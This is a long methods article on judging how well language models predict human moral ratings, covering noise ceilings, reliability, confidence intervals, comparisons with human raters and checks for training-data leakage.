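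Averaging over different models works better, because some errors are made by only one model. GPT-4.5 rated waving to a friend in one's own room 4.7 points too low, perhaps because it interpreted the scene in an unusual way, while the other three models in the study were at most 1.13 points too high. The average of the four is only about 0.7 points off. But the models' errors were also correlated, with coefficients between 0.29 and 0.60 for different pairs of models. All four rated kissing at the cinema as more acceptable than people did. They also rated mumbling there as much less acceptable than people did, and their average for it is still 2.6 points below the human mean. Strimling and colleagues suggest that the models' ratings reflect the bad reputation of mumbling in general, although in a cinema it is the considerate way to talk.

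## How high could the correlation be, and how many people is a model worth?

The human mean for each scenario, which the measures so far treat as the correct answer, is an estimate. A different group of raters from the same population would have produced a slightly different mean, and no model can predict that random difference. Even a model that predicted the whole population's mean ratings exactly would therefore have a correlation below 1 with the published means.

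The standard error of a mean is the standard deviation of the individual ratings divided by the square root of the number of raters. With 100 raters per statement, as in the data from Mickelberg and colleagues, the standard error is about 0.05 points for sneezing in a meeting, where people agreed, and 0.19 for taking $50 from a found wallet, where they disagreed. With 30 raters, the standard error for the wallet statement would be 0.34.

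### Reliability and the noise ceiling

Whether errors of this size matter depends on how far apart the scenarios are, and researchers can check that by splitting the raters. They divide each scenario's raters at random into two halves, compute a mean for each half, and correlate the two sets of means over all the scenarios. The result is the split-half correlation. It understates how dependable the full means are, because each half has only half the raters. The Spearman-Brown formula corrects for this:

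reliability = 2c / (1 + c)

Here c is the correlation between the halves. If c is 0.67, the reliability of the full means is 0.80. With k times as many raters as each half has, the reliability is kc / (1 + (k − 1)c).

Reliability is the share of the variance in the observed means that reflects real differences between scenarios, and the rest is chance. A perfect model would give the real values, and its correlation with the observed means would be the standard deviation of the real values divided by that of the observed means. That ratio is the square root of the reliability, so a reliability of 0.80 allows a correlation of at most about 0.89. This limit, called the noise ceiling, is higher than the reliability because the split-half method compares two noisy sets of means, whereas a perfect model's predictions have no noise.

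Dividing the observed correlation by the ceiling, which is called the correction for attenuation, estimates what the correlation would have been with unlimited raters. If the model's answers also vary from one run to the next, the divisor becomes the square root of the product of two reliabilities, that of the human averages and that of the model's answers. The corrected correlation can exceed 1 if the reliability is underestimated, so it is best to report it next to the uncorrected one.

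### A wide set and a narrow one

Reliability can also be computed without splitting the raters into groups, as 1 minus the ratio of the average squared standard error to the variance of the means. The table applies this formula to two sets of scenarios. The wide set has the spread of the 464 scenarios and, for simplicity, assumes 100 raters per scenario. The narrow set is the 16 disloyalty scenarios, which had about 30 raters each. The standard deviations of individual ratings are assumed, and the value is lower for the disloyalty scenarios because their raters had only five options.

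| | Wide set | Disloyalty |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the human means | 2.2 | 0.41 |
| Standard deviation of individual ratings (assumed) | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Raters per scenario | 100 | 30 |
| Standard error of a mean | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Reliability | 0.995 | 0.81 |
| Noise ceiling | 0.998 | 0.90 |
| GPT-3.5's correlation | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| Corrected correlation | 0.95 | 0.68 |

The standard errors are almost the same, but the ceilings differ because the means are more spread out in one case than in the other. An error of 0.18 points is trivial when the means run from -4 to 4, but serious when they all lie within a point and a half of each other. Range restriction lowers correlations for the same reason.

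Noise in the human means therefore explains almost none of the gap between 0.95 and 1 in the 2023 study. Even if each of the 464 scenarios had only 30 raters, whose ratings had a standard deviation of 1.9, the ceiling would be 0.99. The rest of the gap is the model's error. Noise doesn't explain most of the shortfall for disloyalty either, since correcting for it raises the correlation only from 0.61 to 0.68.

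A narrow set needs many more raters than a wide one. Under the same assumptions, the disloyalty scenarios would need about 67 raters each for the ceiling to reach 0.95. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (Conde, Grandury and colleagues, 2026), a guide to collecting ratings of words, reports that most such ratings have a reliability above 0.9 with only 10 to 15 participants. That number is reasonable for a large, varied list but would be too small for comparing 16 similar acts of disloyalty. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2026) finds that, for many common measures, even five to ten responses per item are too few for a dependable significance test.

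Splitting one sample also misses differences between samples. The two means for the soccer player who fakes a foul are about a point apart, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance and that splitting either sample in half would not reveal. Where more than one human dataset exists, Conde and colleagues recommend comparing the model's correlation with the correlation between the separate datasets, which is usually a lower and more realistic benchmark.

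*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), a benchmark of simulated survey respondents, argues that an accuracy figure for individual answers can't be interpreted without both a ceiling and a trivial baseline, such as a prediction from demographics alone. For moral scenarios, the equivalent baseline is a program that only sorts acts into good and bad. Such a program did as well as GPT-4o-mini on the 30 items from Schröder and colleagues.

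### How precise is the correlation itself?

More raters make each mean more precise, but they do nothing about the choice of scenarios. Another 464 scenarios of the same kind would have given a somewhat different r. The usual way to put a range on it is Fisher's transformation, which converts r into a quantity whose sampling error is roughly the same at every value:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)], with a standard error of 1 / √(n − 3)

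Here n is the number of scenarios. To get a 95% confidence interval, we take the values 1.96 standard errors above and below z and convert them back into correlations.

For r = 0.95 and n = 464, z is 1.83 with a standard error of 0.047. The interval for z runs from 1.74 to 1.92, which converts to correlations of 0.94 and 0.96.

Suppose a study reports r = 0.92 between a model's and people's average ratings in four experimental conditions. The standard error of z is 1/√1, or 1, and the interval runs from -0.35 to 0.998, so the result is compatible with a nearly perfect match, no relation or even a modest negative one. This holds even if thousands of people produced the four averages, because n is the number of conditions being compared, not the number of people.

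Intervals for single topics are also wide. GPT-3.5's correlation is 0.61 on the 16 disloyalty scenarios (interval 0.16 to 0.85) and 0.41 on the 17 authority scenarios (interval -0.09 to 0.74). These intervals overlap too much to tell which topic the model predicts better.

Fisher's interval assumes that the scenarios are independent, but sets of moral scenarios often contain near-copies. The 464 scenarios include two about girls who break curfew, two about people who spray-paint public buildings and two about fathers who choose their sons' careers. If a model's rating of one father is too harsh, its rating of the other probably will be too, so the second scenario adds less evidence than an unrelated one would.

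The 68 sentences in Cho and colleagues' test describe only 17 acts, so they aren't fully independent. The interval around Qwen's correlation of 0.97 runs from 0.95 to 0.98 if n = 68, and from 0.92 to 0.99 if n = 17. The right interval is somewhere between the two, probably closer to the wider one. Strimling and colleagues' scenarios have a similar problem, because a model's error about mumbling can recur in all 15 situations.

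Near-copies among the 464 scenarios matter little for the 2023 result. Even if the scenarios contained only as much information as 150 independent ones, the interval would be 0.93 to 0.96. The interval describes only what would happen with more scenarios of the same kind, so it doesn't cover different kinds.

A researcher who can afford only a fixed number of ratings has to choose between adding scenarios, which narrows the interval, and adding raters per scenario, which raises the ceiling. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) describes a Google Research framework for making this choice when a model is tested against people's ratings.

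### Why one person is easy to beat

Correlations are hard to picture, so some researchers compare the model with individual people. Strimling and colleagues computed how far each of their 555 participants was, on average, from the group mean, and did the same for the models. GPT-4.5 was closer to the mean than every participant. Gemini 2.5 Pro was closer than 99.5% of them, GPT-5 than 99.1% and Claude Sonnet 4 than 98%. Participants could answer only in whole numbers, but when GPT-4.5's estimates were rounded in the same way, it was still closer than 553 of the 555.

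This is a real achievement, but one person's opinion is a poor estimate of an average. If individual ratings of a statement have a standard deviation of s, a randomly chosen person's rating has an expected squared error of s², and any estimate less than s points from the mean does better. For the $50 taken from the wallet, the mean is -2.35 and s is 1.88, so every estimate from -4 (the worst possible rating) to about -0.5 (hardly bad at all) beats a random person's rating on expected squared error.

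The participants also gave their own views, while the models were predicting the average. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the comparison is still fair because someone who rates how appropriate an act is reports a shared norm more than a personal taste. That is plausible for ratings of belching in church, but less so for moral ratings, since many people hold moral views they know are unusual and would not change them to match the majority.

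A better question is how many people's ratings researchers would have to average to do as well as the model. The squared error of an average of k independent raters is s²/k, so the answer is roughly

k = s² / (the model's average squared error)

Strimling and colleagues had about 40 ratings per scenario and a median standard error of 0.32, which implies a standard deviation of about 2 points for individual ratings. If the ratings follow a bell curve, one person's rating is off by about 1.6 points on average, and the average of k people's ratings is off by about 1.6/√k. GPT-4.5 was off by 0.68, so it was roughly as accurate as the average of six people's ratings. Claude Sonnet 4, which beat 98% of the participants, was roughly as accurate as the average of three or four.

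### The number needed to beat

In *Large Language Models and the Wisdom of Small Crowds*, the cognitive scientist Trott (2024) used new human ratings to measure directly how many people a model is worth. He was testing the idea, raised by Dillion and colleagues, that a model trained on the writing of millions of people captures something like their combined judgment.

He called his measure the "number needed to beat", the smallest number of people whose averaged ratings match an established set of human ratings significantly better than the model's ratings do. An earlier paper, Trott's *Can large language models help augment English psycholinguistic datasets?* (2024), used a simpler benchmark, the correlation between each person's ratings and the mean of everyone else's. That benchmark shows how a model compares with one person but not with a group.

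Trott used four published datasets of ratings of English words:

- concreteness, or how physical a word's meaning is
- valence, or how positive or negative it is
- relatedness, or how close two uses of one word are, such as a marinated lamb and a friendly lamb
- iconicity, or how much a word's form resembles its meaning, as with "slurp"

He divided the words into lists of about 50 to 84 items and recruited new participants in the United States, aiming for ten per list. He removed people who failed an attention check or whose ratings barely correlated with the published ones. GPT-4 received instructions as close as possible to those the original participants had read.

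For each list, he then drew random groups of one person, two people, three people and so on. He averaged each group's ratings, correlated the averages with the published ratings, and compared the result with GPT-4's correlation on the same list. The table gives his results using Spearman's rank correlation.

| Rating | GPT-4 | Average individual | Number needed to beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relatedness | 0.80 | 0.78 | 2 |
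| Concreteness | 0.80 | 0.67 | 3 |
| Iconicity | 0.60 | 0.37 | 5 or 8 |
| Valence | 0.75 | 0.55 | 11 |

The two figures for iconicity come from comparing the correlations as a ratio and as a difference. In all four cases, GPT-4 did better than a single person but worse than a fairly small group. Trott concludes that GPT-4 reflects the judgment of more than one person, but not of a particularly large crowd.

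These are ratings of words rather than moral acts, and Trott warns against applying the number for one task to another. Valence has the highest number and seems closest to a moral rating, since both run from bad to good, but rating a word's pleasantness is much simpler than judging whether a soldier should have shot.

The valence figure is also the least reliable of the four. After exclusions, 142 people remained for 17 lists, about eight per list, so groups of 11 could come only from the few lists with enough people. With Pearson's r instead of Spearman's, no group size beat GPT-4 on valence, and GPT-4 was no better than the average individual on relatedness. Trott suggests that researchers might use whichever measure gives the lower number, to avoid overrating the model.

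Noise in the published ratings lowers the model's correlation and the human group's in the same proportion, so the ratio between them stays about the same. This holds only if the model had not seen the published ratings. A model that had seen them would also reproduce their chance errors, which no new group of people could do.

### Closer to moral judgment

Judging whether a comment is toxic is closer to moral judgment than rating a word is. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) used 120 online comments. At least 50 Americans from each group studied had said whether they personally found each comment toxic. Models estimated what percentage of a group, such as women, would find it toxic. A single model estimate for women was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own answers.

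The study also compares models with people more fairly than the comparison with Strimling and colleagues' participants did, because other people received the same prediction task as the models. A single model estimate was more accurate than a single person's prediction. People tended to underestimate how many would find a comment toxic, and their guesses varied more. Averaging more people's guesses improved accuracy only up to a point, because people share some misconceptions. Averaging people's own answers has no such limit if the sample is representative, so with enough respondents it will always become more accurate than a model that is even slightly biased.

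A single person's yes-or-no answer is an especially easy prediction to beat. It counts as either 0% or 100%, so a program that always said "50%" would have a smaller expected squared error than one person on any comment that between 15% and 85% of people find toxic. Three to five yes-or-no answers are also worth less than three to five ratings on a nine-point scale.

The formula for k also gives a rough figure for the 464 moral scenarios. After the best linear correction, GPT-3.5's ratings typically missed the human means by about 0.7 points. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, that is as good as averaging four or five people. With a standard deviation of 1 it would be two people, and with 1.9 about seven. The uncorrected ratings would be equivalent to fewer people. On a set of scenarios this varied, a correlation of 0.95 is about as good as a panel of five people, and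 one random person's ratings would have a correlation of about 0.83 with the average.

### How many survey respondents?

Survey researchers have asked the same question about opinions, usually by having a model play many respondents and averaging its answers. Their results vary widely. *Synthetic social data* (2025) compares six models with answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. One randomly drawn person was closer to the true average than the model's simulated sample in 47.5% of cases, and two people were closer in 60.8%, so by this measure the models were worth between one and two respondents. Sixteen people were closer in more than 86% of cases.

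Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, get much larger numbers with a different method. A thousand simulated answers give a very narrow confidence interval, but it is centred on the model's average and may miss the human average. So the researchers take questions with known human answers and find the largest number of simulated answers at which the interval still usually contains the human average. Their estimate of how many people the model represents is half of that number, after an adjustment for how much they had widened the intervals. For 385 questions on American public opinion, GPT-4o had the highest estimate of eight models, at about 58 people. For school mathematics questions, where the models had to imitate pupils' right and wrong answers, every model's estimate was about 20 or below.

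Huang and colleagues used deliberately cautious intervals, which are wide enough for a model with fairly large errors to get a high number. GPT-4o's 58 therefore doesn't mean that it is as good as a poll of 58 people. At that sample size, their formula gives an interval that extends at least 0.36 points either side of the estimate, on a scale from -1 to 1. An ordinary 95% interval from 58 real answers would extend only about 0.15 points if the answers had a standard deviation of 0.6. The method is more useful for comparing models or subjects, and such comparisons show that a model's worth on one subject is a poor guide to its worth on another.

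A model can also be valued by how much it adds to human answers that researchers already have. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) used human answers to correct the bias in simulated ones, on questions about nutrition, politics and economics. Combining the two was worth at most 14% more respondents than the human answers alone, or 14 extra people in a survey of 100.

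## Had the model already seen the scenarios or their ratings?

A model that had been given people's published ratings, in its training data or in the prompt, could match them without predicting anything. This problem is called leakage, or contamination. It is a risk for the 464 scenarios because all of them come from published papers. OpenAI has not released GPT-3.5's training text, so outsiders can't search it directly for the scenarios.

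Learning from what people write about right and wrong is not leakage. If a model gives kicking a dog a harsh rating because its training data included thousands of angry remarks about cruelty to animals, it is using the kind of knowledge that researchers want to test.

### What can leak

The text of a scenario is the least harmful thing to leak into a model's training data, since the prompt contains it anyway. Such a leak matters mostly as evidence that the model may also have been trained on the table of ratings published with the scenarios.

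Leaked human ratings are a bigger problem than leaked scenarios, because the model can repeat them. It would then reproduce their chance errors too, so a correlation above the noise ceiling would strongly suggest leakage. GPT-3.5's correlation of 0.95 is below the ceiling, which is about 0.998 for a set of scenarios this varied. This is only weak evidence against leakage, since a model that had seen some of the ratings could also fall below the ceiling.

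A model can learn a paper's finding without seeing any of the paper's data. Effron found that people judge a misdeed less severely after reading about it several times. A model trained on that finding could simulate a participant whose ratings become less severe with each repetition, and a researcher might mistake the result for a replication.

Near-copies are easy to overlook. Psychologists reuse each other's materials, and the sources of the 464 scenarios overlap. The table shows six acts that appear both in the data from Mickelberg and colleagues and in another source, with only slightly different wording.

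| Act | Mickelberg mean | GPT-3.5 | Mean in the other source | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated a menu for a foreigner | 2.54 | 2.45 | 2.25 (Effron) | 2.45 |
| Helped a neighbour move a piano | 2.35 | 2.45 | 1.96 (Effron) | 2.45 |
| Fed a stranger's parking meter | 2.52 | 2.45 | 2.25 (Effron) | 2.45 |
| Looked for the owner of a briefcase | 2.92 | 2.45 | 3.07 (Effron) | 3.45 |
| Bribed a landlord to repaint their flat first | -1.51 | -2.45 | -2.20 (Clifford) | -3.45 |
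| Cheated at cards | -1.91 | -2.45 | -2.60 (Clifford) | -2.45 |

A model trained on the Clifford vignettes but not the Mickelberg statements would still have a rough answer for some of those statements. Removing exact duplicates from the training data would not prevent this.

The pairs also allow a small test of whether GPT-3.5 recalled each source's own ratings. If it had, its two ratings of an act should differ as the two human means do. It gave the same rating twice in four of the six pairs. In the other two pairs, the landlord and the briefcase, its ratings differed in the same direction as the human means, but by a full point each, whereas the human means differed by 0.69 and 0.15. This looks more like sensitivity to wording than recall, although six pairs are too few to be sure.

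### The checks behind the 2023 result

In their technical notes, Dillion and colleagues give three reasons for believing that GPT-3.5 had not seen the scenarios. All three are weak.

They gave the model the openings of five scenarios, and it did not continue them with the original words. For example, one scenario is about a person who risked their life to rescue an animal from a burning house, but in the model's version the animal was up a tree. Models can reproduce word for word only part of their training text, however, so a failed completion doesn't show that the text was new to the model. The openings were also short. "Person X sold their house to" has many plausible continuations, and a model trained on the scenario might still produce a different one from the original.

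One of the five openings, about saving a man from a car, was already a complete sentence. The model commented on it, calling the act incredibly heroic, so its answer doesn't show whether it could have recalled the rest.

All five openings came from statements that Mickelberg and colleagues published in 2022, the year OpenAI released text-davinci-003, so the statements had little or no time to get into the training data. The Clifford vignettes had been in print since 2015, and the notes include no completion test for them.

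The second reason is that about ten rated examples in the prompt can't represent some 465 varied scenarios. This is correct, but it concerns only leakage through the prompt, not what the model read in training. The prompt also needs a check for near-copies of test scenarios. One of the 16 scenarios that the researchers set aside for examples is about pushing into the queue at a theatre, and the test set contains almost the same act from Effron's list. None of the four examples in the posted prompt has a near-copy in the test set, so the overlap probably made no difference to the result.

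The third reason is that Dillion and colleagues averaged the ratings and converted them to a scale from -4 to +4, and the ratings would be almost impossible to find online in that form. This argument fails for the 144 Mickelberg statements, because those participants had already used a scale from -4 to +4. The mean for kicking the dog, for example, is -3.31 in both the original paper and the 2023 data.

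The conversion gives little protection for the other sources either. Linear rescaling doesn't change the strength of a Pearson correlation, so leaked ratings on the original scale would help a model just as much. If we number the five options for the Clifford vignettes from 0 to 4, the conversion only adds a minus sign. A model that had seen ratings from several sources would still have to put them on a common scale, because the correlation's strength is sure to stay the same only if all the scenarios are rescaled in the same way. The prompt's instruction and examples would help it do that.

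### What the ratings themselves suggest

The posted data provide better evidence against exact recall of the ratings. None of GPT-3.5's 464 ratings is identical to the human mean for the same scenario. If the model had recalled even a tenth of the Mickelberg means, about 14 of its ratings should match them to two decimal places. Instead, it often repeated certain values, such as -2.45 and 3.99. The model could still have drawn on a vaguer memory, for instance that people had rated some act as very bad.

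We can also ask how much a partial leak would matter. Suppose that the model recalled a share p of the human means perfectly and had to predict the rest. If the recalled scenarios cover the scale as widely as the others, the correlation on the scenarios it had to predict would be

r(rest) = √[1 − (1 − r²) / (1 − p)]

where r is the correlation over all the scenarios, and the model's ratings have already had the best linear correction. The formula follows from putting all the remaining error on the scenarios that did not leak. With r = 0.95, a leak of a quarter of the ratings would leave a correlation of 0.93 on the rest, and a leak of half would leave 0.90. Only a very large leak would change the picture: if 80% of the ratings had leaked, the correlation on the rest would be 0.72. The headline figure for such a varied set is therefore fairly robust to leakage, more so than a correlation within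 one topic.

Later models trained on web text collected after 2023 may have seen the scenarios, the human ratings and GPT-3.5's ratings, because the page with the technical notes now shows every scenario with both ratings. The page also prints the five openings with their correct endings, which makes them unreliable for future completion tests.

Collecting new human ratings of the old scenarios, as Schröder and colleagues did for 30 of them, does not remove the problem, because the new averages will resemble the old ones and a model that had memorized the old ones would still do well. GPT-3.5's ratings could help detect such a leak. Later models may share some of its errors without having seen its ratings, but if a model repeatedly gave exactly 2.45 or -2.45 where GPT-3.5 did, without such numbers in its prompt, its training data very probably included the page.

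### Searching the training text

If the developers have published a model's training data, researchers can search it for the scenarios. They usually break each text into overlapping runs of a fixed number of words or tokens (the words and word pieces a model processes) and look for those runs. Short runs find more copies but also more coincidental matches, while long runs miss copies with a few words changed.

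This choice matters for the near-copies. The two versions of the landlord scenario share a run of 11 words and the two versions of the menu scenario share a run of eight, so a search for eight-word runs would find both pairs. It would miss the piano scenario, whose versions share only four words in a row. A search for the moral ratings also has to cover tables and data files, where the numbers are likely to be.

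Researchers usually can't search the training data of closed models, so they search the web instead. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) did this for 513 questions from MMLU, a well-known set of multiple-choice exam questions. They searched for the first 150 characters of each question and counted it as contaminated if the top five results contained both the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. By this standard, 13.8% of the questions were contaminated. They treat this figure as a lower bound on exposure, because a search engine doesn't cover everything that developers collect. But the figure could also be too high, because text on the web is not necessarily in a particular model's training data.

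### Completing a text or a missing word

Researchers can run a completion test on any model they can prompt. They split a text in two, give the model the first part, have it choose the most probable next token at every step, and compare its output with the real second part. Some require an exact match, and others allow a few changed characters.

The test can miss texts that the model has read, and it can also succeed on texts that the model has not read. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) showed the second problem in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained a model from scratch and collected 50-token passages whose second half it could produce when given the first. They then deleted every exact copy of those passages from the training data and trained a new model on the rest. The new model still completed about 40% of the passages.

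Some of these passages survived in near-copies or shorter fragments, and others were simple patterns, such as counting, that a model can continue without having seen them. When the researchers also deleted partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%. In another experiment, they trained a model to complete six chosen texts, using training sets built to contain none of the overlapping runs of text that a standard search looks for. If a model completes a long and unusual passage, that is still good evidence that it saw something very close to the passage, though perhaps not in the document the researcher has in mind.

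*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats the removal experiment with OLMo-2-1B, a small model with searchable training data. Many of the passages the model could complete were software licences and other boilerplate, which appear on the web in huge numbers of copies. A model is much less likely to be able to complete a list of moral scenarios from one paper's appendix, so a completion test could easily miss that it had seen the list.

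Masked-word tests hide one word and ask the model to fill it in, but it is hard to know how often a model would succeed by guessing. Reddy and Karmakar hid the longest content word in each MMLU question, and the six models they tested recovered it 47% of the time on average. They compare this with a chance rate of about 0.002%, the score expected from picking words at random from the dictionary. Anyone who knows English would do far better than that, because the rest of a sentence often makes the missing word easy to guess.

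They also hid one wrong answer option and asked the model for its text. They counted a question as memorised if the model recovered either the hidden word or at least half of the hidden option, and on average 72.5% of the questions met this test. The web search had flagged 13.8% of the same 513 questions. The gap is too large for both figures to measure the same thing, and the model surely guessed some of the hidden text without having memorised it.

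DeepSeek-R1 recovered no hidden word or option exactly but partly recovered 77% of the options, which Reddy and Karmakar interpret as a distinctive form of memorisation. However, it answered only 29% of the ordinary questions correctly, compared with 53% to 83% for the other models, so it seems at least as likely that the researchers' program misread its answers.

The best word to hide in a moral scenario is an arbitrary detail that few readers could guess, such as the $50 in a found wallet or the clown costume of a hospital visitor who rides the bus for four hours. Running the same test on newly written scenarios would show how often the model guesses such details by luck.

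### Memory of questionnaires

The most systematic study of psychological material leaking into training data covers questionnaires that researchers often use to describe models' personality or values. In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models on four of these questionnaires. One was the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures how much weight a person gives to care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The others measure personality traits, general values and antisocial traits such as narcissism.

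They used five tests:

- The model received the name of a questionnaire and the number of an item and had to recite the item. The researchers then scored how similar in meaning its answer was to the original.
- The model had to fill in the most informative word of an item, which a psychology expert had chosen.
- The model had to assign each item to the trait or value it measures.
- The model had to say how many points each answer option earns, including for items with reversed scoring.
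- The model had to choose the answer that would produce a given score.

The third test uses the F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) for each trait or value. Precision is the share of the model's assignments to that trait or value that are correct, and recall is the share of the items belonging to it that the model found. A perfect score is 1. The figures for the last two tests are average errors in points, so lower is better.

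| Test | Average of 21 models | GPT-5 | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting an item (similarity) | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Filling in the hidden word | 39% | 79% | 16% to 41% |
| Assigning items (F1) | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.2 with five categories |
| Scoring the options (error) | 0.44 | 0.01 | 1.60 or 1.94 |
| Hitting a target score (error) | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.73 or 2.17 |

Han and colleagues conclude that most models have been contaminated with these questionnaires, but the baselines make the evidence look more mixed. For reciting items, the baseline is the similarity between an item and a general description of the trait it measures. The average model's recitations were no closer to the real items than these descriptions were.

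For the hidden words, the researchers had no model that certainly hadn't seen the questionnaires, so they used a score near the bottom of their 21 models as the baseline for each questionnaire, a choice they call heuristic. For the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, the baseline is 25%, compared with an average of 35%. GPT-5 recovered 81% of that questionnaire's hidden words, which is hard to explain without some memory of it. But GPT-5 is also better than older models at guessing words from context, and the study included no newly written items that would separate memory from guessing.

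The F1 of 0.94 is the most impressive number but the weakest evidence of leakage, because a model can work out the scoring of many items from their meaning. The baseline of 0.2 comes from assigning items at random, whereas a person who had never seen the questionnaire could assign most items correctly by understanding them. For example, a statement about compassion for people who are suffering obviously belongs under care.

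An average can also be based on only a few answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an average similarity of 0.95 for reciting items from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, by far the highest of any model. But it refused 97% of the requests, so that average comes from about three answers out of 96.

The personality and values questionnaires showed more signs of leakage than the other two. Han and colleagues suggest that this is because those two are better known. They point to citation counts, which range from 3,369 for the questionnaire on antisocial traits to 12,560 for the one on personality. By the same reasoning, scenario lists from less famous papers should leak less. However, the study didn't test whether models know how people had answered the items, which is the most important question for moral ratings.

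### Measuring how probable a text is

Some tests use the probabilities that a model assigns to a text. At each position, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The researcher takes the logarithm of the probability of each token that actually comes next and averages these over the whole text:

L = (1/T) Σ log p(token t | all earlier tokens)

where T is the number of tokens. Training raises the probability of the training text, so an unusually high L suggests that the model has seen it. But plain sentences have a high L anyway. A sentence about solving a crossword in the newspaper would be probable even if nobody had ever printed it, so better versions of the test compare L with its value for a rewritten sentence or with another model's L for the same sentence.

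These tests need the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide for text that the user supplies. Their reliability is also in doubt. Liu and colleagues report that other researchers found many evaluations of such tests to be flawed, because the texts a model had seen differed in other ways from those it hadn't. If the seen texts are older, for instance, a test can appear to work when it is only detecting their age. A more basic problem, which Liu and colleagues also mention, is that it can be unclear what counts as having seen a text, because so much ordinary language recurs.

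A sharper version of this test uses the ratings. The researcher gives the model a scenario followed by its published mean, such as -3.31, then repeats the scenario with nearby values, such as -3.29 and -3.34, and compares the probabilities the model assigns to them. The last decimal of a human mean is practically random, so a model that had never seen the ratings should not consistently assign the published value a higher probability. If a model does so across many scenarios, that is strong evidence that it has seen the ratings.

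### Asking for the published result

A researcher can also ask the model what it remembers. Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, had language models reanalyse the data from 180 published studies, and wanted to check whether the models could recall the original results. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 the reference and main claim of each paper but no data. They then asked whether it recognised the paper, what the paper had found and in which direction, what the main test statistic was, and how confident it was on a scale from 1 to 10.

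Claude Opus 4.7 reported knowing 14 of the 180 papers. None of the effect sizes it recalled was within 0.2 standard deviations of the published one. That makes word-for-word copying of results unlikely, but the prompt told the model not to guess, and a number can influence a model's other answers even if the model doesn't state it. Holtdirk and colleagues say the result doesn't rule out subtler effects. Having read a study could help a model choose a suitable analysis even if it can't recall the effect size.

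A researcher can ask the model for the mean rating of each moral scenario twice, once naming the source paper and once not. If naming the paper brings the model's answers closer to the paper's means, the model has probably learned something from it. Even if naming it makes no difference, the model may have learned the ratings without connecting them to the paper.

### Comparing older and newer scenarios

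A dataset that appeared after a model's training data ended cannot have leaked into that data. In his work on word ratings, Trott compared GPT-4's ratings of iconicity (how much a word sounds like what it means, as "slurp" does) with human ratings released after OpenAI had trained the model. The rank correlation was still 0.59. He also checked that the match did not depend on words that had appeared in earlier iconicity datasets.

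The 0.59 for iconicity is well below the 0.86 that GPT-4 reached on an older set of judgments about how similar two words are. People also agree less about iconicity, which could explain the gap even if the older set had not leaked into the training data. On both sets, GPT-4 matched the average ratings at least as well as a typical individual did. Comparing old and new material helps detect leakage only if the two are equally difficult, which for moral scenarios means a similar range of average human ratings and similar kinds of act.

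The 2023 data allow a rough comparison of older and newer scenarios. The Clifford vignettes had been available for seven years when OpenAI released the GPT-3.5 model text-davinci-003, and the Mickelberg statements for less than one, so the vignettes were more likely to be in its training data. The model's mean absolute error was 0.59 points for all the vignettes and 0.71 for all the statements. Leakage would produce this pattern, but the statements also include dozens of neutral acts, such as winning at karaoke, that the model rated inaccurately. Among acts with a human mean of -1 or lower, the model was no more accurate on the 116 older scenarios (an error of 0.64) than on the 41 newer ones (0.57).

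Publication dates are only a guide to what a model had already seen, since a paper can circulate as a preprint long before a journal publishes it. Developers also update models after the main training run, sometimes with newer text. And a new scenario can be a near-copy of an old one, as in the bribed landlord example.

### Does naming the experiment change the behaviour?

A model may have been trained on the findings of a famous experiment and give responses that match them. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested this by running classic psychology experiments on language models in four versions. The prompt either named the experiment or presented it as an ordinary task, and it used either the textbook material or new material with the same structure.

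The clearest results come from Solomon Asch's conformity experiment. In the original, participants said which of several lines matched another in length, after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. About a third of the responses followed the group. Bose's version replaced the actors with scripted answers attributed to other participants. When the prompt did not name the experiment, all three models almost never followed the group. When the prompt named it, gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, followed the group in 83.3% of cases with the textbook material and in 39.2% with invented symbols in place of lines. In some of its answers, it stated the correct length but then answered differently.

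The name alone hardly changed the two Llama models' answers. But when the prompt also described the participant as warm and cooperative, the larger model followed the group in 46.2% of cases with the textbook material and in only 3.8% with the invented material. One would expect this drop if the model was recalling a particular experiment.

People tend to prefer a safe option when outcomes are described as gains and a gamble when they are described as losses. gpt-oss-120B showed this effect only when the prompt named the experiment, and the effect was larger with invented content than with the textbook version. The model was therefore not just repeating the textbook figure, although it may have learned what such experiments usually find. People also tend to continue a failing project because they have already spent money on it, but the model did not show this bias in any version.

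The prompt supplied the experiment's name, so these results don't show whether a model recognises a classic experiment unaided. The name could also work as an instruction, since a model could infer from "conformity experiment" that it should conform. Bose points this out and suggests giving the wrong name as a further test, but did not run that test. Only the conformity experiment used more than one model, and each version of an experiment used a single scenario.

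In moral psychology, this lesson applies more to experiments than to lists of items. The 2023 prompt named no study, and rating someone who steals office supplies gives a model little to act out. But if a researcher asks a model to take part in a replication of the moral repetition effect, the model may reproduce the published effect just because the prompt mentioned it.

### What a sound leakage report would contain

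No single test can clear a set of moral scenarios, so a good report would combine several and give enough detail for others to repeat them:

- the exact model version, the end of its training data as its developer states it, and the date on which each scenario and each table of ratings first went online, including preprints and data files
- a search for near-copies among the scenarios, against older scenario lists and against any rated examples in the prompt
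- a search of the training data where they are open, covering the ratings as well as the text, with the length of the matching runs
- completion and masked-word tests on a random sample from every source, with the same tests on unpublished scenarios to show how often the model succeeds by guessing
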